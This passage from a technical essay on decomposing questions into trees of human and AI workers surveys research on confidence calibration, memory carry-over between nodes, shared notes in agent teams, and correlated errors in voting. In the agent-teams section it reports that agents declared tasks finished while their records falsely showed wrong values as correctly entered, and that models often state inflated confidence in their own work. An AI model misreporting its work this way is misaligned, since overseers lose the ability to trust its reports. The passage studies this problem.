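Measuring agreement requires extra runs and, like voting, misses any error the runs share. Word probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models, and reasoning can make them unreliable. Once a model has written "the answer should be C", it will give C a very high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

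*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested models tuned on human feedback, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The confidence these models stated when asked was usually better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with half the calibration error. But *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that stated confidence was often too high, though calibration tended to improve in more capable models. Much of the belief that models are overconfident dates from that period.

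A person can also state a percentage, and a researcher can pay her for accurate estimates. Her actions may reveal her confidence too, as when a quiz player interrupts a question to answer it. On a yes-or-no subquestion, a pure guess is right half the time, so neither a model nor a person should report less than 50% confidence in the chosen answer.

When the parent only needs to know which answer to check, it can avoid percentages. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a direct test of discrimination, in which a model sees two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly.

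### People and models on the same questions

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest direct comparison. Between late 2023 and early 2025, the researchers gave up to four chatbots and Americans recruited on Prolific the same five tasks: predicting football results and Oscar winners, identifying quick drawings, and answering trivia and questions about an unnamed university. The people and chatbots rated their confidence in each answer and estimated how many of their answers were right.

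The chatbots estimated their totals more accurately than people did in 13 of 24 comparisons and less accurately in 7. Their discrimination was better than people's in 10 of 28 comparisons, worse in 4 and about the same in 14. The table shows two of the tasks.

| Task | Worker | Expected right beforehand | Actually right | Estimated right afterwards | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 drawings | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
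| | GPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 0.48 |

On the trivia, people's confidence did not distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones (AUROC 0.50). But they got only 52% of these two-option questions right, and someone who is guessing throughout has no basis for being surer of the answers that turn out to be right. On the drawings, where people knew some items and not others, their confidence distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as the chatbots' did.

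These AUROCs also pool everyone's answers, which makes people look worse than they are individually, because one person's 90% may mean the same as another's 70%. When Cash and colleagues scored each football predictor separately, the average AUROC was 0.62, compared with 0.52 for the pooled answers. ChatGPT's AUROC also rose, but by less. A parent that receives child answers from five different people has the same problem as the pooled scores, because it gets their numbers without information about how each person uses the scale.

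Expert players did better against models in *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), a set of live quiz matches. A moderator read out clues that grew steadily easier, and a team could interrupt to answer when its confidence was high enough. GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers far more often than the human teams, especially on the hard early clues. Sung and colleagues conclude that people were less accurate than models but generally better calibrated. However, the contest favoured people, because the question writers could see a model's guesses and were told to prefer clues that drew confident wrong answers from it, and many of the players had years of practice at deciding when to interrupt.

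Some newer models have caught up with at least one person at reporting confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 15 models and a volunteer answered 200 private multiple-choice questions and reported their confidence in each answer. The volunteer, who had a minute per question and could search the web, got a Brier score of 0.105 (lower is better), and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both got 0.103. Five models scored worse than they would have by guessing every answer and reporting 25% confidence.

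Gemini and the volunteer had equal Brier scores, but the volunteer's confidence reports were more informative because Gemini was right 82.7% of the time and the volunteer only 70.5%. If each had reported their true average accuracy as their confidence on every question, Gemini would have scored 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. Gemini's actual reports improved on that baseline by 28%, and the volunteer's by about 50%. One volunteer is still very weak evidence about people in general.

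### Overconfidence and difficulty

Language models and people are both overconfident on average. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and found an average confidence of 88% with 79% of answers right. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect, which Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff described in people in 1977.

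To vary only the difficulty, Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, then give the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. The true chances came from official life tables. For the one-year range, the models reported an average chance of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they reported 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

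Part of this effect can arise without vanity or flattery, because a worker who notices only some of what makes a question hard will lose accuracy faster than confidence as questions get harder. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's confidence responded even less to difficulty than people's did. Asking for the confidence and the answer in separate prompts narrowed the difference.

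Models also report their confidence more accurately when they reason before answering. In the life-table test, the correlation between stated and true chances averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings than ordinary models built on the same base. On one set of trivia questions, Qwen2.5 chose the 85% or 95% confidence band for more than 80% of its answers, and its ECE was 0.129. A reasoning version had nearly the same accuracy and an ECE of 0.042.

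On very hard tasks, newer models are still far too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models review software repairs that the same model had written. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra predict which of 87 open mathematical conjectures it would settle.

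| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Software repairs | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Software repairs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |

The mathematics result somewhat overstates the model's overconfidence. The model chose the conjectures itself and kept only those it gave at least a 50% chance, so the selection was bound to favor conjectures whose chances it had overestimated. It also solved nine open problems, so its low success rate doesn't mean the model is weak. Neither study had people make the same predictions, so neither can show whether people would have been less overconfident.

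Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, was underconfident on all four kinds of question in ConfidenceBench. Most subquestions in a tree are more like those questions than like open conjectures, because a problem is divided to make the pieces easy. A designer who assumes that every model is overconfident could adjust a model's reported confidence in the wrong direction.

### Whether workers revise their confidence

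People seem to learn something about their own performance from doing a task. In the study by Cash and colleagues, people's estimates of their scores were more accurate after the drawings than before, and did not become significantly less accurate on any task. GPT-4's estimate for the drawings became less accurate. It expected 13.2 right, got 12.5, and afterwards estimated 16.1. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates became more accurate on both tasks it took. Neither people nor models got feedback on which answers were right during the main rounds, so the study tested whether they noticed their own difficulty rather than how they responded to results.

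In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered each language model nine programming jobs in a row, paying a dollar for each success and taking a dollar for each failure. Each model had a 50% chance of being able to do any given job, and it saw whether it had succeeded after each job it accepted. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the jobs, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before. At the end, every model still predicted a success rate above 50%.

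The successful models mostly learned to be more cautious about everything. Their AUROCs rose only slightly, so they had not become much better at telling which jobs they could do. Barkan and colleagues did not test people. Cash and colleagues showed both people and chatbots the right answers in a short practice round before the drawings and the two question tasks. But they asked for estimates of the total only after that round, so those estimates cannot show whether the feedback changed anyone's confidence. The common claim that people correct their confidence and models don't is therefore only partly tested, and Sonnet is an exception.

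### Ten answers at 95%

Suppose a root answer needs ten child answers, all of which have to be right, and each child reports 95%. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If each child is really right 75% of the time, the chance is:

0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056

If a tree succeeds only when all ten of its workers are right, and their errors are independent, overstating confidence by 20 points at each node can make a chance of under 6% look like 60%. This happens when each worker reports 95% confidence but is right 75% of the time. Ten careful but underconfident people, who report 75% when they are right 95% of the time, would lead the parent to abandon a tree that works more often than not.

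If each of ten children is right 75% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 6% if their errors are independent and 75% if they always err together. Real trees lie somewhere in between, and multiplying the confidences doesn't show where.

Average confidence can mislead even when the children are well calibrated. If nine answers are certain and one is a coin toss, the average confidence is 95%, but the chance that all ten are right is 50%. Children that discriminate will report lower confidence in the doubtful answer, so the parent can check it.

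### Sending doubtful nodes to another worker

A common rule is to pass a subquestion to a second worker when the first one's reported confidence is below a threshold. A constant bias in the reports does little harm under this rule. If a child always reports confidence 15 points too high, the parent can recheck answers with less than an 80% chance of being right by setting the threshold at 95%.

If the bias varies with the level of confidence, a designer can fit a curve to answers with known results. A common choice, Platt scaling, can be written as:

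corrected confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(αx + β)), where x = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the stated confidence, and the designer chooses α and β to fit past results. With α = 1 and β = −1.85, a stated 95% becomes 75% and a stated 80% becomes 39%. Any positive α keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC does not change.

Rescaling therefore cannot make confidence scores better at separating successes from failures. For GPT-5.2-Codex, Kaddour and colleagues used this correction to cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, but the AUROC stayed at only 0.58. (An ECE of 0.01 is smaller than the chance error in a sample of 100 tasks, so it would probably be larger on new tasks.) A designer could learn from the corrected scores that about a third of the repairs work, but would get little help in choosing which to recheck.

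Suppose 25 of 100 child answers are wrong, and a flawless second worker can redo only 25 of the 100. If confidence reports don't help identify the wrong answers, those 25 will include about six of them, and accuracy will rise from 75% to 81%. If the reports identified every wrong answer, accuracy would reach 100%. Reports that only weakly separate right answers from wrong ones would help explain why, in the GPT-5-mini experiment, only 9 of the 85 questions whose answers people could have corrected reached them.

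Even badly inflated confidence can be useful if it ranks answers well. In the study of open conjectures, the model solved four of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or higher, and five of the other 70. Someone with time for only 17 problems would have done much better to choose those.

A designer can sometimes improve the ranking by changing the question. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing model to look for bugs before stating its confidence, Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57. GPT's AUROC did not improve, because the instruction lowered its confidence about equally in good and bad repairs. Each model was tested on only 100 tasks, so the two gains could be due to chance.

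The choice of second worker also matters. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models whether they could answer various questions, yes or no. One model's replies predicted other models' success about as well as its own. The replies seem to reflect how hard a question is for models in general, so a second model is a poor choice for nodes the first one doubts, unless it is clearly stronger or has different evidence. A person may fail on different questions, depending on the task. In the study by Cash and colleagues, people and chatbots mostly struggled with the same drawings but with different trivia questions.

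### What to record and how many answers to score

The record for each node should include the exact subquestion, the answer, the stated confidence and the wording used to ask for it. It should also identify the person, or the model's version and effort setting, and note whether the confidence was given before or after the answer. A designer can mix in subquestions with known answers to find out how often the worker is right.

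The number of scored answers needed follows from ordinary sampling error. To estimate a worker's accuracy a to within a margin m, 95% of the time, the designer needs about:

n = 3.84 × a(1 − a) ÷ m²

Estimating the accuracy of a worker who is right about 75% of the time takes 72 scored answers for a margin of ten percentage points and 288 for a margin of five. This is enough to correct a constant bias in the worker's stated confidence. Separate corrections for five levels of confidence require about five times as many answers, or 1,440 for the smaller margin. A five-point margin is still wide for a ten-node tree. If errors are independent, the chance that all ten nodes are right is about 3% at 70% accuracy (0.70¹⁰) and about 11% at 80% (0.80¹⁰).

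Measuring discrimination takes a similar number of answers. With 134 football predictions from ChatGPT, the 95% interval for its AUROC ran from 0.45 to 0.65, so its confidence could have been useless or moderately useful. With 600 answers about drawings, the interval for GPT-4 ran from 0.72 to 0.79. Repeated runs on the same few subquestions provide less information than the same number of runs on different subquestions, because they share errors.

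It is much easier to collect this many answers from a model. A person who spends 90 seconds on each subquestion would need more than seven hours to answer 288 of them, and the correction for her confidence reports would not fit the next person. A model can answer them in minutes, and its correction applies to every node where that model does similar work. If the developer updates the model or the designer changes the prompt, the correction no longer holds and the designer has to score a new set.

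## What workers carry from one node to the next

Using a worker's past answers to decide how far to trust the next one assumes that the worker doesn't change between answers. A model doesn't change if a program calls it afresh at each node, because its input contains nothing from the other nodes. A person who works on several nodes remembers them, so her tenth answer may depend on the previous nine.

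Suppose Hospital A's records give the date a doctor referred each patient and the date the patient booked. The average wait fell from 47 days last year to 38 this year if counted from referral, and from 40 to 31 if counted from booking. Both definitions give a fall of nine days, but two fresh model calls, one for each year, might use different definitions. If one reports 47 days for last year and the other reports 31 for this year, the root worker sees a fall of 16 days, even though neither child miscounted.

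A person who worked both nodes would probably pick one definition of waiting time and keep to it. But her next subquestion might be how long patients waited at the second clinic, which also takes walk-in patients. If she still measures the wait from booking, she leaves them out, whereas a fresh worker would have no earlier definition to apply.

### What people carry over

A person's judgment of one item can depend on the item before it. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested for this in several sets of Mechanical Turk judgments with a simple model:

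score = β₀ + β₁ × previous score + β₂ × expert score + random error

If workers judge each item on its own merits, β₁, the effect of the previous answer on the current one, is zero. When workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale, β₁ was 0.030 for good workers, so each score moved slightly towards the one before, and 0.192 for workers who failed the quality checks. (The average score from at least 15 good workers stood in for an expert score.) In two yes-or-no tasks, by contrast, a "yes" made a "yes" on the next item less likely.

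These effects are small for careful workers, but averaging does not remove them if everyone sees the items in the same order. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was still 0.12 after averaging the scores of 15 workers. The comparison did not adjust for the quality of each translation, so some of the gap may reflect real differences. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that the errors vary between workers and averaging can reduce them.

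In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator noticed that they gave texts lower subjectivity scores after reading several highly subjective ones in a row. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) describes order effects as well established in moral decisions. A worker at Hospital A who has just read three furious complaints may likewise rate a fourth as less serious than a worker who had not read them would.

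People also carry over skill. The influence of the previous translation on good workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last, which Mathur and colleagues attribute to workers getting used to the scale. After its early trials, Ought wanted a mostly persistent group because people needed time to learn to divide questions well and to agree on a strategy. Replacing the worker at every node would discard that experience.

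The same memory can give a worker more context than the limit allows. If the worker who found the second clinic in the announcements later gets this year's records, she already knows about a change that those records don't mention. In Ought's 2018 sessions, such knowledge could also have spread through the participants' chat. Ought doesn't report how much information leaked.

In 2020, Ought showed judges root claims without evidence, which tested only for outside knowledge. A judge could still learn something from one step of a tree and use it on another. To detect that, a researcher would have to compare judges who had seen other steps with judges who had not.

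### What copies of a model share without memory

Separate calls to the same model share its habits, so they can make the same choice at every node with no record of earlier choices. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave models each of five programming problems 50 times, with no earlier conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 3 different programs for one problem and 8 for another, but 45 for a third. GPT-4.1 wrote between 35 and 47 different programs for each problem, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 50 for every problem.

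These counts depend on the settings. The researchers used low randomness, which makes repetition more likely. They also counted two programs as different if they differed by even one character, so Gemini's 50 programs may have used far fewer than 50 methods.

Shared habits can keep branches consistent by accident. If a model nearly always measures waiting time from the booking date, two fresh calls will probably both do so. But they may differ if their nodes receive different material, for example if last year's spreadsheet puts the referral date first and this year's puts the booking date first. A designer therefore can't rely on a model's habits to keep branches consistent, or assume that fresh calls will make independent choices.

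### When a model sees its earlier work

A designer can choose to pass a model notes, files or the whole conversation from earlier nodes, but doing so can make its later answers worse. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller open models tested, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

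To find out why, the researchers replaced the earlier answers in the conversation with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A fall in accuracy therefore meant that the model was making new mistakes rather than passing along old ones.

The more errors the history contained, the more new errors models made at turn 100. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, in which a model learns to produce a likely continuation of its input, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely. Larger models handled a long history better, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier answer was right. But their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

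The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers weakens the tendency to continue a pattern. They also note that the program removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the models' new reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Asking other models to work step by step did not have the same benefit.

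The test with altered histories doesn't show that reasoning models in general are immune to their earlier errors, because it covered only one family of them, on a very simple task. In the study by Nam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning, but its accuracy on geometry problems still fell when the conversation contained a wrong answer presented as its own. The average fall across Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 37%.

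The two tests also correspond to different situations in a tree. Sinha and colleagues gave the model a new step each time, much as a worker gets a new subquestion at each node. Nam and colleagues' test is closer to retrying a failed node, since they repeated the same question and the model could give its earlier answer again.

When a model retries a failed task, a fresh call that doesn't include the failed attempt often seems to work better. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) tested programming models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters that had written a faulty program. Models that saw the program often wrote nearly the same one again. Having them reflect on the failure reduced the copying, but the smallest model still scored 6.1 percentage points lower than with a fresh call. In the largest model, reflection only matched a fresh call and used 2.5 times as many output tokens. Current frontier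 models are much larger and may learn more from a failed attempt.

Even a history without errors can impair a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra text in the input made two models reason for less time and check their work less often. When the models were prompted to check everything again, they reviewed the same reasoning for longer and gave better answers without the extra text than with it.

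Sinha and colleagues improved one model's results by showing it only its most recent turns, which worked because the task was to keep a running total, and that needs only the last value. A node in a tree often needs even less, just its subquestion and its material, and a fresh call provides only those. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals was less reliable. It helped some models at first but filled their context, and the reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

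### Notes and histories in agent teams

Large teams of agents (models that use tools and work through many steps) usually need shared memory. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work, and they submitted their proofs to a shared file store.

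Anthropic's first attempts at the project failed because separate agents lost track of what the others had done. The team then moved to a platform with a shared graph, which linked each statement to the smaller statements it had been split into and showed which pieces were ready to work on. The graph is a decomposition tree that every worker can consult, under a much looser context limit than Ought's.

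The 1,000 agents also started from a shared glossary of written definitions. This works unusually well in mathematics because the proof checker rejects a step that misuses a definition. No similar check would stop the worker at the child node for Hospital A from writing "wait" and counting from the wrong date.

Shared notes help only if workers read them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that each served a different user but had to share something, such as a budget or a group food order. In all four environments, the results were worse than when one agent served everyone. Preventing agents from placing an order until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than running the task again. The agents served people with different wishes, so separate memories did not cause all of the trouble.

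Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) also advises companies to use fewer separate contexts in some cases. It reports that one agent with access to specialised instructions often did better than a set of subagents, and describes a company whose dozen specialist subagents made it hard to give customers a consistent experience. It still recommends fresh contexts for parallel tasks whose intermediate work can be thrown away afterwards. Most nodes in a tree are tasks of this kind. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle as long-lived equals. A parent and child in a tree have the first kind of relationship.

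The information a note gives about past errors can matter as much as whether there is a note at all. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through a task and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same point. In one set of 319 cases, the first agent had entered a wrong value in a plan. The table shows how many of the next two or three entries ended up right.

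| History given to the new model | Entries right |
|---|---|
| Error left in, with a note that contains no information | 51% |
| Error left in, with a note that gives the correct value | 66% |
| Error left in, with no note | 50% |
| Error rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 44% |

The rewritten history contained the right value but made the results worse because the plan still contained the wrong one. In 272 of the 319 cases, the wrong entry was among those the researchers scored, so a model that treated that entry as already correct was unlikely to correct it. The rewritten history and the helpful note differed in position and apparent author as well as in truth, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of honesty.

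A second experiment gives similar results. After an agent tried to change a database, the new model saw a message reporting either success or failure. A success message lowered the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28% when the change had not happened, and raised it from 38% to 49% when it had.

Agents also leave misleading records by themselves. In 393 of 1,074 runs that an agent had declared finished, the task still contained a wrong value that the agent's history recorded as successfully entered. If the worker on the Hospital A node corrects last year's average from 44 days to 40, the shared notes should therefore keep both figures, mark 44 as wrong, and record whether anyone has updated the calculations that used it.

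### Fresh workers, persistent workers or a glossary

A designer who wants consistent branches has to give up some independence between them.

| Design | Consistency between branches | Independence between branches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh worker at each node | Depends on clear wording and shared habits | Highest, though copies of one model still share its habits |
| Same worker at several nodes, with memory | High, including for terms nobody thought to define | Lowest, since an early mistake or impression can affect every later node |
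| Fresh workers with a shared glossary | High for the terms it defines | Lost for those terms, mostly kept for everything else |

Whether consistency or independence matters more depends on how the parent will use the answers. If it will subtract one child answer from another, consistency matters more, since an error that affects both answers equally cancels out. Independence matters more when a second worker is checking the first, because a checker who inherits the same definition will probably repeat the same mistake.

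For most trees of models, giving each fresh call a short glossary seems the best starting point. The glossary should include definitions, such as "a wait runs from booking to the first appointment", but not findings, such as "waits fell after the rule", which could lead the children towards an answer. Each child should be able to report that a definition doesn't fit its material. Otherwise the glossary would exclude the second clinic's walk-in patients at every node. A wrong entry affects every branch that uses it, and a later section covers how such shared errors affect the root answer.

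With people, a designer can keep the skill and avoid most of the leakage by letting the same group work on many trees but giving each person only one node per tree. A tree with 20 nodes then needs 20 people, and the group needs a rule against discussing the content of nodes until the tree is finished.

### Finding inconsistent branches

The easiest check is to have each child return its interpretation with its answer, as suggested earlier for vague wording. But workers do not always describe their methods accurately, and may not realise that they chose one interpretation over another.

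A more reliable check gives both branches a few of the same records and compares the results. If a share p of records would reveal the difference between two definitions, the chance that k shared records include at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

At Hospital A, patients who book on the day of their referral have the same wait under both definitions. If half the patients do this, five randomly chosen records have a 97% chance of revealing the mismatch. Some shared records may already exist, since a patient who booked in December and saw a doctor in January could appear in both years' files. Matching results show only that the branches agree, and both may be using the wrong definition.

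To find out whether earlier nodes affect later ones, a researcher can rerun a model's node with and without the history, and compare the difference with the variation between repeated fresh runs. A person cannot forget the earlier nodes, so the researcher has to randomly assign people to work through the nodes in different orders. If those who read the clinic's announcements first give a different average for this year's wait than those who started with the records, the earlier work has affected their answers.

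## How node errors combine into a wrong root answer

The tree for Hospital A has four nodes: last year's average wait, this year's average, the search for other changes, and the root worker's recomposition. Suppose that a mistake at any of them makes the root answer wrong, and that each node is right 90% of the time. If the nodes err independently, the chance of a right root answer is:

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

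Workers who each make one mistake in ten therefore produce a wrong root answer about one time in three.

A designer can put three workers on each node and take the majority answer. On a yes-or-no subquestion, the vote is right if at least two of the three workers are right:

vote is right = 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

tree is right = 0.972⁴ ≈ 0.89

This assumes that the three voters err independently. Suppose instead that all three make half of their errors together, perhaps because they misread the same column heading. A shared error then makes all three wrong 5% of the time. Each voter also has a separate chance x of a mistake, where 0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, so x is about 0.053. The vote is then right 94.2% of the time, and the tree 79%.

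| Errors the voters share | Tree is right, three voters per node | Tree is right, unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | Nearly 100% |
| Half | 79% | 81% |
| All | 66% | 66% |

If the voters share half their errors, using a thousand of them instead of three improves the tree by less than three points.

Voting at each node is also more accurate than voting only on the root answer. Running the whole tree three times and voting on the root answer takes the same 12 calls, but the result is right only 73% of the time, even with independent errors. This is because a single mistake spoils a whole run, and voting at the node can remove the mistake before it spreads.

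### Errors that fall together

Errors shared by voters at the same node are harmful, but errors that coincide across different nodes can help. Suppose a tree has four nodes, each with one worker who is wrong in 10% of runs. If all four nodes fail in the same runs, the tree is right 90% of the time. If half of each node's errors coincide in this way, it is right 77% of the time. If no two nodes fail in the same run, it is right only 60% of the time, because each error spoils a different run.

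In early results from EleutherAI, accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than independent errors would predict. GPT-3's accuracy on nested sums such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, worked out step by step, fell from 66% at one level of nesting to 39% at two and 17% at three. If the levels had been equally hard and their errors independent, accuracy would have been 44% at two levels and 29% at three. The longer expressions probably made each step harder, since the share of replies with faults such as unbalanced brackets rose from 4.5% to 46%.

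On EleutherAI's trees of functions, GPT-3's accuracy was higher than it would have been if errors at different nodes were independent. GPT-3 was right 22% of the time at depth 1 and 5.7% at depth 2. A depth-2 problem takes about three evaluations. If each had an independent 22% chance of being right, all three would be right only 1% of the time. Every evaluation in a problem uses the same function definitions, so GPT-3 may have tended to get all the evaluations right in some problems and all of them wrong in others. Some problems also repeated a calculation, which would also make evaluations more likely to be right or wrong together.

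### One good branch and one weak link

Some trees need only one correct branch to get the root answer right. Suppose the root worker sends four workers to four sources, each of which mentions the second clinic, and each worker has a 90% chance of noticing it. If their errors are independent, all four miss it in about one run in 10,000. Errors that coincide make this failure more likely. All four miss the clinic about 5% of the time if half of their errors coincide, and 10% of the time if all of them do.

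Accepting a report from any one branch also makes the tree vulnerable to false reports. If nothing else changed at the hospital and each worker has a 10% chance of wrongly reporting a change, the root worker receives at least one false report 34% of the time. This design is therefore safest when the parent can check a report, for example by opening the announcement that the child cites.

Ought's weakest-link rule, which accepts a claim only if every step passes, has the opposite weakness. Suppose an argument has four steps and the judges are right about each one 90% of the time. They accept a sound argument 66% of the time. If one step is bad, they accept the argument only by missing that step and passing the other three, which happens about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9³). The rule therefore rejects many true claims and accepts few false ones, as it did in Ought's depth-2 trees. It protects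 less well when the bad step is persuasive. If judges miss that step half the time, they accept 36% of the bad arguments.

### How often models make the same mistake

The value of a vote depends on how often the voters share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined this in two public sets of answers to multiple-choice questions. In the Helm leaderboard set, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In the HuggingFace set, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

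Random picking is a weak baseline, because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible. People would probably also agree more often than chance, but Kim and colleagues did not test people.

Using models from different companies reduces shared errors less than one might expect. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their wrong answers only 2.2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar pairs from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture added 7.6, and high accuracy added about 5. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection.

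Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

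Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions agree 82% of the time. If they instead agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers' full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the rise.

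Stronger models can still be the better choice, even when their errors are shared. If every node is right 99% of the time and the voters share all their errors, the four-node tree is right 96% of the time. With three independent workers voting at each node, each right 90% of the time, the tree is right only 89% of the time. As models improve, they make fewer errors, but voting removes a smaller share of the errors that remain.

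The best figures for comparing how correlated errors are among people and among models come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. In the four-node tree where voters share half their errors, the correlation between two voters is 0.47. If errors on right-or-wrong questions were as correlated as these forecasting errors, the tree would be right about 72% of the time with a vote of three models at each node, and 83% to 87% of the time with three people.

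That contrast is probably too large. If a forecaster's error is the forecast minus the outcome, everyone's errors move together whenever an unlikely event happens. One forecaster who always said 60% and another who always said 55% would have perfectly correlated errors. The human range also comes from separate 2014 research, so the people and the models may have faced different questions.

In the GPT-5-mini experiment described earlier, the errors of the people's majority and of the model on the same questions correlate at about 0.29, calculated from the shares that each got right. Part of this correlation arises because certain datasets were hard for both. Adding people to a vote may therefore bring in more independent errors than adding another model, but these people were much less accurate than the model, so they could still have made the vote worse.

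People often make the same error when the question itself misleads them. About half of the answers in the Moses experiments treated a flawed question as sound, so a majority vote would often have accepted the false premise. Adding workers didn't correct the misunderstood request in Turkomatic either.

Some questions similarly mislead many models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models got wrong. On some of them, every model chose the same wrong option from a list of ten. A few of those questions may have a wrong answer key, which would cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

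### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took voting at the node much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, so a model that is right on 99.9% of moves would make about a thousand mistakes.

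MAKER gave each move to a fresh call of gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model. The call received the strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The program kept making calls until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. If p is the chance that a single answer is right, k the required lead and s the number of steps, then with independent errors and only one competing wrong answer:

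chance that every step is right = [1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k]^(−s)

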